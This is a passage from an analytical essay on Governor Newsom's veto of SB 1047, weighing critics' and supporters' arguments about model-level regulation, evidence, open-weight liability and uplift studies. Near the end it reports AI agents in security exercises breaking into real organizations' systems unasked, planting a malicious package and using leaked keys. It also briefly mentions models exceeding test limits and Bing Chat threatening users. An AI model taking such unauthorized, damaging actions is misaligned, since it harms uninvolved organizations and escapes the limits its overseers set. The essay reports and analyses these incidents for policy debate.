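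Newsom's three categories show why Ball was worried. A dentist's office that uses AI to write appointment reminders handles sensitive data, because the reminders concern people's health. A rule for everyone who handles such data would cover tens of thousands of small businesses, while SB 1047 would have covered a handful of developers. Newsom had already signed one fairly modest rule of this type, AB 3030, which requires certain healthcare providers to tell patients when AI has written a message about their clinical information. Mowshowitz, who had been on the opposite side of SB 1047 from Ball, agreed with him that regulating by function is what really burdens "even the most basic functions".

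Ball proposed breaking the bill into smaller pieces instead. He suggested that opponents and supporters might agree on audits of frontier models, protection for whistleblowers at the leading labs or some kind of transparency requirement. These would all be rules for developers, regardless of how anyone used their models. Ball, the bill's most persistent newsletter critic, was therefore more open to limited model-level regulation than Newsom appeared to be in his veto message.

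Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, blamed the critics for the danger Ball described. In a post that thezvi quoted, Hammond wrote that opponents would regret refusing the narrow approach, and added, "This is what 'safety isn't a model property' gets you." He expected California's next attempt to be a far worse bill, shaped by the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. He had some reason to expect this, since Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast popular with people worried about AI, was already asking whether they should join unions and other groups behind one very large AI bill. Ball conceded that worse bills were possible and said that people on his side needed to be smarter, friendlier and less cynical.

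Ball's position looked better at first. SB 53 also regulated the developers of frontier models, and New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which is close to one of the pieces Ball had offered to discuss. Hammond's prediction looks better now. In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommended baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow. These would be much broader than the bill Newsom vetoed, but they are still a proposal. He was also responding to a series of accidents with AI agents rather than to an essay from 2024.

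### How much of the argument survives

In May 2024, before the veto, the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He accepted several of their points but argued that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it or the place where people use it. He wrote that choosing between them takes skill, and that blanket statements excluding one or the other don't help. Narayanan and Kapoor had already conceded some of this by allowing exceptions, so O'Keefe disagrees with them mostly about how many exceptions there are. He disagrees more sharply with Ng's unqualified version of the argument.

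Later technical work supports the middle position. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) lists three places where a developer can limit what an AI does: the data it learns from, the model's internal weights and the system around it. It recommends using all three because none is enough alone.

Mowshowitz attacked use-based rules more directly. He argued that a sufficiently capable general model can quickly be turned to almost any purpose, and that once a developer has released its weights, nobody can control what people do with it. A hospital will obey a rule about how to use AI, but hackers, terrorists and hostile governments won't. He concluded that only the developer can prevent a catastrophe, and that the ability to cause one is "absolutely" a property of the model.

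This is a strong objection to Newsom's remedy but a weaker one to Narayanan and Kapoor's, because a defence such as a spam filter works without the criminal's cooperation. Their approach depends on whether there is a good defence at the point of attack, which varies by threat. Phishing has one. For biological weapons, suppliers could check who is buying laboratory materials, which would help if materials are the hard part, but less if AI made them easier to obtain or do without. Narayanan and Kapoor criticized an OpenAI study of biological threats for leaving open whether AI could help an attacker obtain a laboratory, chemicals and equipment.

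Mowshowitz is also right about models' abilities. Whether a model can find an unknown flaw in a power company's software depends largely on the model, and a developer can test for it before release, whereas whether an email is harmful depends on who sends it and why. SB 1047 would have required developers to check for such abilities by assessing whether a model was "reasonably capable" of causing or enabling a critical harm. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted much the same information, to warn defenders.

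The argument does succeed against the next step in the bill, which prohibited releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk". To judge that risk, a developer would have had to estimate how many people might misuse the model and how well banks, hospitals and power companies could defend themselves, which it couldn't learn by testing the model. The reasonable-care standard would have made a wrong estimate easier to excuse, but the decision would still have depended partly on a guess about the outside world.

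None of this shows that a legislature has to choose between regulating models and regulating uses. The final text of SB 1047 stated that its duties were "cumulative" with those in other laws, so Newsom could have signed it and still asked for rules on hiring software or medical AI. Narayanan and Kapoor gave good reasons to think that a law about models would not be enough, but the absence of rules for hospitals did not give Newsom the reason he needed to think California would be better off without such a law.

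The argument is weakest when AI causes harm without anyone misusing it. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) quotes OpenAI's later statement that such agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". A rule for deployers would not have applied to anyone, because the agents were still in testing and had no customer or application. SB 1047 anticipated this problem, since its definition of a safety incident included a model autonomously doing something other than what a user had asked, if that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

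Newsom no longer seems to believe that the law should concentrate on uses. Jeanne Kuang of CalMatters (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, described a "change of tune" that September, when he asked state agencies how to require an emergency shutdown mechanism, an idea from the bill he had vetoed. The governor's November recommendations call for independent testing during training, before anyone has used the model, as well as during development and deployment.

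### Whose argument Newsom made

Of the newsletter critics who wrote before the veto, Ng came closest to Newsom's argument. He said that the danger lies in applications, gave healthcare as an example and wanted the law to apply there. Newsom expressed the same idea in terms of high-risk environments and critical decisions. Howard's argument is less similar. He wanted to regulate systems instead of models, but his proposal kept a compute threshold for the whole system, which Newsom would presumably have disliked for the same reason he disliked the bill's threshold. Lambert also faulted the bill for regulating models and not whole systems.

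Newsom emphasized context, as Narayanan and Kapoor did, but he meant something different by it. They meant information that a model doesn't have, namely who is asking and what that person will do next. He meant the sector in which an organization uses AI and the importance of the decisions it makes. Their reasoning leads to spam filters, monitoring and better defences, while his leads to rules for hospitals and banks. He could have reached his position without their argument about phishing.

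He also contradicted their central claim in the same letter. Just before complaining that the bill ignored uses, he warned that small, specialized models might become more dangerous than large ones. There he was treating danger as a property of the model, which also conflicts with Ng's position. Newsom seems to have adopted the conclusion that regulators should look at uses without accepting the theory behind it.

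Lee later agreed with the conclusion, and Ball argued against it. Newsom could have found the objection outside newsletters. According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary, Google, Meta, OpenAI and several industry associations had also objected that the bill regulated how companies develop models rather than the harms from using them.

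## The objection that the bill lacked an empirical basis

Newsom's third objection was that SB 1047 was not based on any study of where AI was heading. In his veto message, he refused to settle for a law "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He wrote that a California-only approach might well be justified, but that it "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

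### What Newsom asked for

Newsom did not explain what a trajectory analysis was, but he named work he approved of. The US AI Safety Institute, a federal body, was drafting guidance to protect the public against "demonstrable risks". State agencies were studying how AI might threaten California's critical infrastructure, under an order he had issued in September 2023. He also praised the bills he had just signed because they dealt with known risks.

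Within two paragraphs, Newsom asked for regulation based on both an analysis of AI's trajectory and known or demonstrable risks. Such an analysis forecasts what AI will be able to do, so it could justify rules against a danger that hasn't appeared yet. But if lawmakers may act only on known or demonstrable risks, they have little use for the forecast. Supporters and opponents of early regulation could therefore both quote him to support their positions.

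Newsom also faulted the bill for lacking an analysis that he was only then commissioning. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) quotes his emailed statement that Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist, and other experts would help California develop the analysis. That effort became the working group that reported the following year. In a press release from the California State Senate, Wiener said he would have welcomed the governor's input while there was still time to change the bill.

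Such a study could begin by giving successive models the same tests of dangerous abilities and plotting the scores over time. Testing a model alone doesn't show what people can do with it, so researchers would also need experiments comparing people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. They could add a count of real accidents and attacks, then forecast the next few years with a realistic margin of error. Such forecasts would be limited because, as Ball had pointed out in Hyperdimensional in February, developers can predict a model's rough benchmark scores before training it, but not every specific ability it will have.

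Researchers have since run quite a few of the experiments with people. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists studies of whether AI helps people with tasks relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Two studies from 2024 found no significant help, while later ones found effects ranging from none to more than fourfold. These results can't be combined into a single trend because the studies used different tasks, some took place in a laboratory and others on a computer, and their sizes varied widely, with 8 participants in one and 153 in another.

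### Narayanan and Kapoor on extinction estimates

On 26 July 2024, two months before the veto, Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. People worried about AI often cite an estimate of the probability that it will cause human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that these numbers look like measurements but are guesses. They wrote that if they predicted an 80 per cent chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for evidence, and that policymakers should ask for evidence behind extinction estimates too.

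They knew of only three ways a forecaster could justify such a number to a sceptic. One is to count similar past events, as an insurer does with accidents among comparable drivers. The insurer's estimate might vary by 20 per cent depending on which drivers it counts, but that is accurate enough for selling insurance. No past event is similar enough to extinction caused by AI to be counted. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

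A forecaster can also calculate a risk from theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin farming worldwide. They can therefore estimate the chance of such an impact, even though no human has seen one. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government.

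That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in 2022 in which AI experts and people with a good record of forecasting tried to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median forecaster at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the forecasters gave figures too close to zero to read off the graph.

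Narayanan and Kapoor showed why past accuracy is a poor guide to whose forecasts of rare events to trust. They imagined two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1 per cent, even for a one-in-a-million risk. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two disagree about only one event in a hundred. Under the logarithmic rule, a common way of scoring forecasts, the accurate forecaster gains roughly 0.01 points on each of those events, or about 0.0001 points per forecast overall.

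An advantage that small is hard to distinguish from luck. After *N* forecasts, chance alone would move the difference between their average scores by about √(0.1/*N*), which falls well below 0.0001 only when *N* is around 100 million. Under the Brier score, another common scoring rule, it takes about a trillion forecasts. No track record would therefore show that a forecaster had exaggerated the risk of extinction ten-thousandfold.

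Narayanan and Kapoor also suspected that estimates of extinction risk from AI were biased upward. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to go into AI research, and the forecasting community overlaps heavily with groups already worried about extinction. The logarithmic scoring rule also gives unsure forecasters a reason to err on the high side, because it imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens.

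Their objection was partly political. They argued that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a guess doesn't qualify. Their example of a burdensome restriction was a limit on releasing open models, which Howard, Lee and others feared SB 1047 would impose. They also worried that if officials multiplied a made-up probability by billions of deaths, even 1 per cent would seem to justify stopping AI development altogether.

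This is a convincing argument against basing a law on a probability of extinction, but SB 1047 didn't depend on one. Its threshold for critical harm was mass casualties or $500 million of damage, and a legislator could think the risk of extinction is unknowable and still expect someone to use AI to attack a power grid. The uncertainty also applies to low estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor asserted that restricting AI development was likely to increase the risk of extinction, and promised to argue for this later. A reader asked how they could know that if the risk was so hard to estimate.

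Narayanan and Kapoor did see a use for forecasts of AI milestones, such as test scores or effects on the economy, because forecasters can build a track record on those. Such forecasts are close to Newsom's trajectory analysis, but Narayanan and Kapoor warned that the milestones are often poor ones. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 people had collectively given a 96 per cent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure because the question defined parity as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, but they didn't think passing exams meant much for policy.

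### Marginal risk

A more practical test had appeared in February 2024, three weeks after Wiener introduced the bill. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), including Narayanan, proposed six steps for assessing how much open-weight models add to the dangers people already face from web searches, older software and closed models. They also worked through two examples.

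| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Turning photographs into intimate images |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat and who would carry it out | Lone hackers, small groups and states | Individuals and online groups, targeting acquaintances and public figures |
| Assess the existing risk without open models | Attackers already use automated tools, some of them free | People have long used Photoshop, and users of one Telegram bot made over 100,000 sexualized images of women |
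| Assess existing defences | Defenders scan for flaws first, add layers of protection and pay outsiders who report bugs | Platforms can take down known images, but the software runs on ordinary devices |
| Look for evidence of marginal risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with an open model | Non-experts can make images of a specific person, and have done real harm |
| Ask how easily new defences could work | Defenders can use the models too | Nobody can recall the models, but platforms can act against specially tailored versions and the images |
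| State the assumptions and uncertainties | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them | People will go on misusing models already released, often on small or encrypted platforms |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk of open models was low for finding software flaws and considerable for intimate images. The fact that no one can take back an open model mattered much more for intimate images than for software flaws. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and judged six of the studies incomplete. They wrote that this didn't make the studies wrong, but that none of the six could show by itself that open models had made society less safe.

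The framework has limits, most of which the researchers acknowledged. It doesn't weigh a model's benefits against its risks or cover unforeseen dangers, and they left AI takeover out of their analysis. The cybersecurity result applied to one technique and to the models of early 2024. The researchers expected their conclusions to change as models improved.

SB 1047 had a marginal-risk test of its own. The first draft, as Ball quoted it, counted an ability as hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". The final version excluded harm from information that ordinary people could find elsewhere. Wiener therefore agreed with Kapoor and colleagues that marginal risk mattered, but they disagreed about who should assess it and when. SB 1047 would have required each developer to assess it before releasing a model. Kapoor and colleagues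 wanted governments to fund independent research first, and to consider further measures if that research showed a serious marginal risk.

Newsom wrote of "actual" and "demonstrable" risks but never compared AI with existing tools, so the critics had a better standard of evidence than he did on this point. A demonstration that a chatbot can explain how a pathogen spreads, for example, would not show whether the chatbot makes anyone more dangerous than access to a library would.

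### "Where's the evidence"

Ball was blunter. In the email that Marginal Revolution published in April, he called parts of the bill "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law". He meant its references to models that commit crimes on their own, causing tens of millions of dollars in damage, and to model weights that "escape" from data centres. (The February draft had put the damage at $500 million.)

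He had argued more patiently in Hyperdimensional two months earlier, agreeing that the harms listed in the bill would be bad and saying that this was why they were already illegal and why governments spent so much on preventing them. But laws against hacking work by threatening people with prison, which has no effect on a program acting by itself. He also said that safety advocates had given similar warnings about GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4. That record is a fair reason to be sceptical of the people who gave the warnings, but it is weaker evidence about the next model, which will be able to do things the last one couldn't.

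In a Strange Loop Canon post published on the day of the veto, Krishnan summed up the dispute over the bill as a push for answers to "why" and "where's the evidence". He distinguished between an AI that improves itself and kills everyone, an AI agent that causes a disaster on its own, and a person who uses AI to do something terrible. He thought the bill had started with the first and moved towards the last as people asked questions, because there was no evidence for the other two, only a few ambiguous signs such as reports that OpenAI's o1 model had gone outside the limits of a test.

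He wrote that to justify acting in advance, lawmakers would have to know roughly what would happen as models got bigger, with the kind of rigour found in climate research. They would also have to believe that AI companies were hiding dangerous abilities or flaws. He acknowledged the comparison of AI companies to tobacco and oil companies, but replied that in those disputes at least one side had science to support it. He wanted the state to study AI through testing and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and to restrict as little as possible in the meantime.

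### Whether to wait

Krishnan and Newsom agreed that the evidence was thin, but they drew different conclusions. Krishnan opposed new overseers and agencies "until you know what to do with them". Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". He also called for proactive guardrails and severe, enforceable consequences for bad actors.

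Narayanan and Kapoor took a position in between. They said that governments should do something about existential risk, and recommended policies that would help even if the risk proved negligible. A requirement to publish safety tests might be one such policy. They rejected only the drastic measures that a high estimate of the risk would seem to require.

Mowshowitz found Newsom's position hard to reconcile with the veto. He wrote on thezvi that SB 1047 would mainly have made companies spending $100 million on a model write, publish and follow safety protocols. Newsom didn't identify any protocol in the bill that the evidence contradicted, or say how much evidence would be enough, though he could reply that he wanted different protocols based on better research.

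In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, Ng quoted the line about the missing trajectory analysis and another praising the federal government's "evidence-based approaches", but he left out the concession. In Newsom's message, the sentence containing Ng's first quotation begins with "I do not agree, however" and immediately follows the sentences calling for safety protocols, guardrails and enforceable consequences. Ng quoted only the part after "however", so his readers would have learned that the governor wanted regulation based on science, but not that he wanted it before a disaster.

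Ng called the bill's requirements "security theater" and its supporters' fears science fiction. He did support more money for research on AI's risks and more transparency about models, and he pointed readers to a plan for both by the computer scientist Dawn Song and others. His letter didn't propose a law requiring either.

### Rules that produce evidence

Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", on the grounds that leading AI researchers had helped to write it. Their involvement shows that experts supported the bill, but expert support is not the same as evidence. Some of those experts had made a better case in August, when Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) wrote to Newsom in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. They said that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but they were confident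 that the risks were "probable and significant enough" to require safety testing and sensible precautions. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are among the most respected researchers in the field, and they thought some catastrophic risks could appear within years.

They also answered the charge of science fiction, writing that if the risks were imaginary, companies should not mind being accountable for them. But an audit costs the same whether or not the danger is real, and a company might reasonably worry about a lawsuit over a disaster that its model had little to do with. Their comparison with aircraft and medicines is stronger, since society did not make those safe by trusting the manufacturers' promises.

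The fullest reply came after the veto, when Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argued in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a lack of evidence is sometimes a reason to regulate. They quoted Newsom's message alongside a letter from Representative Zoe Lofgren and others. They distinguished substantive rules, which limit what a developer may do, from process rules, which govern how it does its work. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. A lack of evidence may be a good reason to postpone the ban, but it is also a good reason to require the label, because the label gives people information they lack.

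They listed 15 process rules that would produce evidence about AI. Several closely match SB 1047, including internal risk assessments, shutdown procedures, incident reports, whistleblower protections and published safety documents with redactions. They also proposed letting courts compare one developer's documents with another's, as SB 1047 would have done.

Without such rules, companies have good reasons not to collect or share the evidence that critics ask for. Casper and colleagues cite Bing Chat, which threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. An engineer's written warning can also help the other side in a lawsuit, so lawyers advise companies to be careful about putting such warnings in writing.

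The history Casper and colleagues describe also complicates Krishnan's comparison with climate science. They quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who write that scientists predicted global warming and the ozone hole before anyone had detected the damage. Those predictions led people to look for it. Casper and colleagues also point out that demands for more proof helped tobacco and oil companies delay regulation for decades. That is a reason to ask who benefits from waiting, though it doesn't make every request for evidence dishonest.

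By their own distinction, however, SB 1047 combined process rules with a substantive one, a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The demand for evidence is a strong objection to that ban but a weak one to testing, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Newsom's argument therefore supported removing the ban better than it supported vetoing the whole bill.

### What researchers have measured since

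The best evidence for the critics is a laboratory study. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people with little laboratory experience who had eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and about half also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests turned off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

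This trial is the kind of comparison Kapoor's group had asked for, and it supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the practical work is the hard part. It also counts against the prediction in Bengio and Hinton's letter that stripping out the bill's basic measures would look like an even clearer mistake within a year. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The group with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and a later analysis estimated that they probably did about 1.4 times as well on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

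Computer-based tests showed a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, multiplying their odds of a correct answer by 4.16. This gives the supporters' case limited help, because answering questions about virology is much easier than growing a virus.

Critics can't assume that the 2025 laboratory result still holds. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was frequently wrong, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only thing holding people back. It also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Another trial would be needed to show whether novices could now finish the work.

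The evidence on cybersecurity has moved further towards the supporters' position. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attacks that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which it linked to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organizations and used AI to rebuild its malware automatically whenever security software detected it. Criminals had AI agents do nearly all the work of stealing login tokens from more than 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours. Anthropic concluded that individuals could now run campaigns that had needed many skilled people a year earlier.

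These cases undermine the 2024 study's assumption that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically, but they do not refute its finding of low marginal risk, which concerned open models and a single technique. Stealing data is also far less harmful than the mass casualties or huge infrastructure losses described in SB 1047. Kapoor and colleagues had also doubted that the developer of a closed model could reliably distinguish an attacker looking for software flaws from someone doing the same work legitimately. Anthropic caught these attackers, but it can't know how many others it missed.

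The accidents are the hardest evidence to reconcile with Ball's phrase about science fiction. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real organizations' systems during security exercises. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

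When Anthropic recreated the situation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models about 30 per cent. The UK AI Security Institute had similar trouble in its own tests of Mythos 5, in which the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorized actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs.

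Nobody had asked for these break-ins, so there is now evidence for Krishnan's second category, an AI agent doing harm on its own. The evidence points to recklessness rather than rebellion. The models were carrying out hacking exercises without their usual safeguards, and Anthropic found no attempt in the four incidents to hide what they had done and no goals beyond the exercise. The damage was far less than $500 million. Nor can anyone use it to calculate a probability of extinction. Astronomers can estimate the frequency of large asteroids from that of small ones, but no law of physics connects small AI accidents to large ones in the same way.

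The same assessment also gives the bill's supporters reason for caution. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, so the testing that SB 1047 required might have missed it too. The company found the incidents later by searching its records. When it disclosed the first three in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it described them as closer to operational failures, but it revised that view six weeks later after examining them further. A duty to report incidents, with outsiders able to check the company's account, would probably have produced better evidence here than more testing.

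## Critics' objections that the veto message left out

Newsom did not use the word "liability" in his veto message. He also did not mention modified copies, open-weight models, perjury, shutdowns or startups, which made up much of what the newsletter critics wrote about. Some of their complaints were out of date by September because Wiener had changed the clauses they objected to, but the complaint about open-weight models still applied.

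### Liability for other people's copies

The argument about copies starts with the bill's definition of a derivative model. In the version of the bill that Chau attacked in From the New World after the Senate vote, the definition covered any copy of a model, modified or not, and any combination of a model with other software. The bill made developers responsible for preventing critical harm from these derivatives as well as from the original.

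The developer of an open-weight model has no control over the copies. In the Lawfare podcast episode *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024), Ball said that OpenAI can see what people ask ChatGPT, while Meta cannot monitor people who download its Llama models.

According to Brookings, a determined person could also retrain the leading open models of 2024 to remove their safeguards in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A developer responsible for modified versions of its model would therefore have been responsible for what strangers did with them. Howard concluded that developers could never release a large open model if they first had to show that it was safe. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that the liability would make organizations even more wary of publishing their weights.

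Ball had made the argument in Hyperdimensional in February, when the bill's wording was stricter. He got GPT-4 to write a phishing email aimed at a wastewater plant, then asked how anyone could rule out such misuse of an open model, whose safety features users can switch off. If a developer could not certify a model as safe, the draft at the time required the developer to "prevent" people from making derivatives that caused critical harm, which nobody could guarantee for a published model.

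The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), required developers to take reasonable care instead. Suppose Meta had spent $200 million on computing power to train a covered model and then published it. Suppose a criminal had then removed the safeguards from a copy for a few dollars and used it to do $600 million of damage to a power grid. California's Attorney General could have sued Meta for failing to take reasonable care, seeking damages and a fine of up to $20 million for a first violation. Meta could not have used its licence to pass that liability on to people who downloaded the model, because the bill voided such terms.

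Meta might have won, but Lee doubted in Understanding AI that a company could safely rely on the defence that its model did more good than harm, for instance by helping other people find security flaws. He expected cautious lawyers to advise against publishing. Ball made a related objection in Hyperdimensional in August, that the bill gave no indication of how much performance a developer had to give up if making a model harder to misuse also made it perform worse.

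Chau's own example, in which a criminal adds a malware link to a harmless email written by an AI model, was weaker. The bill's final text had an exclusion for combined software that would probably have applied, and its cyberattack clause covered only models that carried out an attack or gave precise instructions for one.

After the veto, Chau wrote in From the New World that the bill was like punishing a carmaker because a customer had mounted a machine gun on the car. The analogy fits one of his examples, someone retraining a model on classified data it never contained, but it fits less well if the model already had the dangerous knowledge and the retraining only removed its refusals.

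### What the $10 million line protected

Supporters answered many of these complaints by pointing to the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the bill's main co-sponsor, stressed that anyone who spent less would have no duties. The threshold also closed a gap in the May version, under which a company could alter someone else's model indefinitely without taking over the liability.

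But the $10 million threshold protects only the person who does the fine-tuning, not the company that published the original model, which is the company Lambert and Lee were worried about. An attack costing $2.50 uses one four-millionth of the $10 million needed to shift responsibility away from that company. Nathan Labenz, who supported the final bill, made a similar criticism in *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*, an episode of his podcast, The Cognitive Revolution. He said very few fine-tuning projects cost that much, so the limit seemed potentially unfair to Meta and too easy on companies building applications.

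Calvin also pointed out that a developer would be liable only for harm it had caused or materially enabled. If a criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, the original developer would not be responsible. But few criminals can train a $100 million model, so this limit would seldom have protected a developer that published a covered model unless an equally capable one was already available.

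The drafting error that seems to leave out cheaply fine-tuned copies might have helped Meta more. But Meta's safety protocol would still have had to describe how its tests dealt with later modifications, including the removal of safeguards, so Meta could not have ignored the $2.50 attack when deciding whether to publish.

Supporters and critics also both appealed to existing law. Brookings argued that developers already owed a duty of reasonable care, so the bill would affect open models only where it required more than that. Chau thought existing liability made the new provisions unnecessary. On Labenz's podcast, Ball replied to the supporters' argument, saying that in practice people struggle to sue software companies for negligence, even when a bug has cost them money. If he is right, letting the Attorney General enforce the duty would have made a real difference.

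Some supporters accepted that the bill might stop certain releases. Mowshowitz told Lee that any releases it did stop ought to be stopped. Brookings conceded that the bill would make open releases harder if a jury thought that publishing a dangerous model without restrictions was careless. Labenz hoped that Hendrycks would find a technical solution. Hendrycks was working on safeguards that users could not easily remove, but the research was at an early stage.

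The critics were therefore right that the bill could discourage companies from publishing the largest models, though Howard overstated this when he said companies could not publish them at all. Whether this was a good reason for a veto depends on how dangerous those models would be. A week after the August amendments, Ben Brooks, head of public policy at Stability AI, was still warning that the bill might suppress open models (Brooks (2024), in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*).

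### Complaints that were out of date by September

The perjury complaint was the most alarming objection and the least accurate. Ball wrote in February that a developer who was wrong about a model's safety would be guilty of a felony. He asked in Marginal Revolution's *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill* (2024) whether Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have founded Apple if they had faced prison over crimes committed with their computers. Chau wrote that the bill would jail developers who failed to predict how people would use their models.

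But perjury in California means stating something as true while knowing it to be false, so an honest mistake about a model would not have qualified. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* likewise says the penalty applied to people who purposefully lied. Critics could still reasonably worry about an ambitious prosecutor. Chau also cited a state Senate committee's estimate that the clause would add hundreds of thousands of dollars to counties' jail costs.

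Wiener removed the perjury penalty in August, leaving false compliance statements to be covered by existing law on giving false documents to public agencies. Chau admitted in *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, published in From the New World, that the bill had improved on criminal liability.

By then, developers also no longer had to certify the safety of an untrained model. The August amendments let them specify their tests before release instead of before training because, as Calvin explained, testing involves trial and error.

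The shutdown duty changed in two stages. Critics had read the early versions as requiring developers to be able to switch off every copy of a model, which is impossible once people have downloaded it. An amendment on 20 June limited the duty to derivatives "controlled by a developer", but the limit did not clearly cover the original model until the August text. On the Lawfare podcast, Ball corrected the host, Alan Rozenshtein, who thought the bill still required a kill switch for open models.

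Howard also saw no reason to require a shutdown mechanism before training. He argued that a model in training is only a list of changing numbers unless someone connects it to outside systems. Despite the amendments, the final bill kept that requirement. It also required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off customers who used enough capacity to train a covered model.

Wiener addressed only one of startups' two complaints, the cost of compliance. In his April submission, Howard listed the fees, audits and lawyers that small companies would have to pay for. The $100 million condition largely resolved this complaint in June. Mowshowitz, who wanted a stronger bill, called the change "The Big Flip" and thought it severely weakened SB 1047 (thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*). Chau wrote in August that the fines could still bankrupt any individual or small company, but the developer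 rules would almost never have applied to either.

The other complaint was that startups would have fewer models to build on. Many use open-weight models because they can't afford to train their own. Lee feared a market where the best models were all proprietary and the open ones were much weaker. Exempting small companies could not have solved this, because the shortage would have come from Meta deciding not to publish its models.

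Newsom had little reason to mention perjury, the certification of untrained models or a kill switch for downloaded copies, because they were no longer in the bill. That does not explain why he also didn't mention open-weight models.

### Innovation and "bad actors"

The message overlaps a little with these arguments where Newsom discusses innovation. He warned that the bill might hold back useful innovation, wrote that the state should not unnecessarily thwart the technology's promise, and noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Howard had warned in April that the bill would drive talented people out of the state, and Chau had warned that it would devastate California's lead in research.

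Howard and Chau said the damage would come from legal costs, fear of lawsuits and the loss of open models. Newsom did not explain how it would happen, and his wording was general enough for an opponent of almost any technology bill to use.

Newsom's complaint that the bill left out small models also conflicts with the case for protecting startups, since a law that covered cheaper models would have covered more small companies. Rozenshtein found the message "extremely puzzling" for this reason. Mowshowitz pointed out on thezvi that Newsom had warned of the bill's "chilling effect" only weeks before objecting that it did not go far enough.

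Newsom did not write that developers should be free of liability for what others do. He came closest to discussing liability when he called for "severe consequences for bad actors". Chau had complained in August that the bill punished AI research "instead of bad actors", and Calvin used the same term for someone who modifies a safe model to make it dangerous. Newsom may have meant that the law should punish criminals and leave developers alone, but he could equally have meant reckless AI companies, because the phrase comes just after he agrees with Wiener and calls for safety protocols.

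### Whether California should act alone

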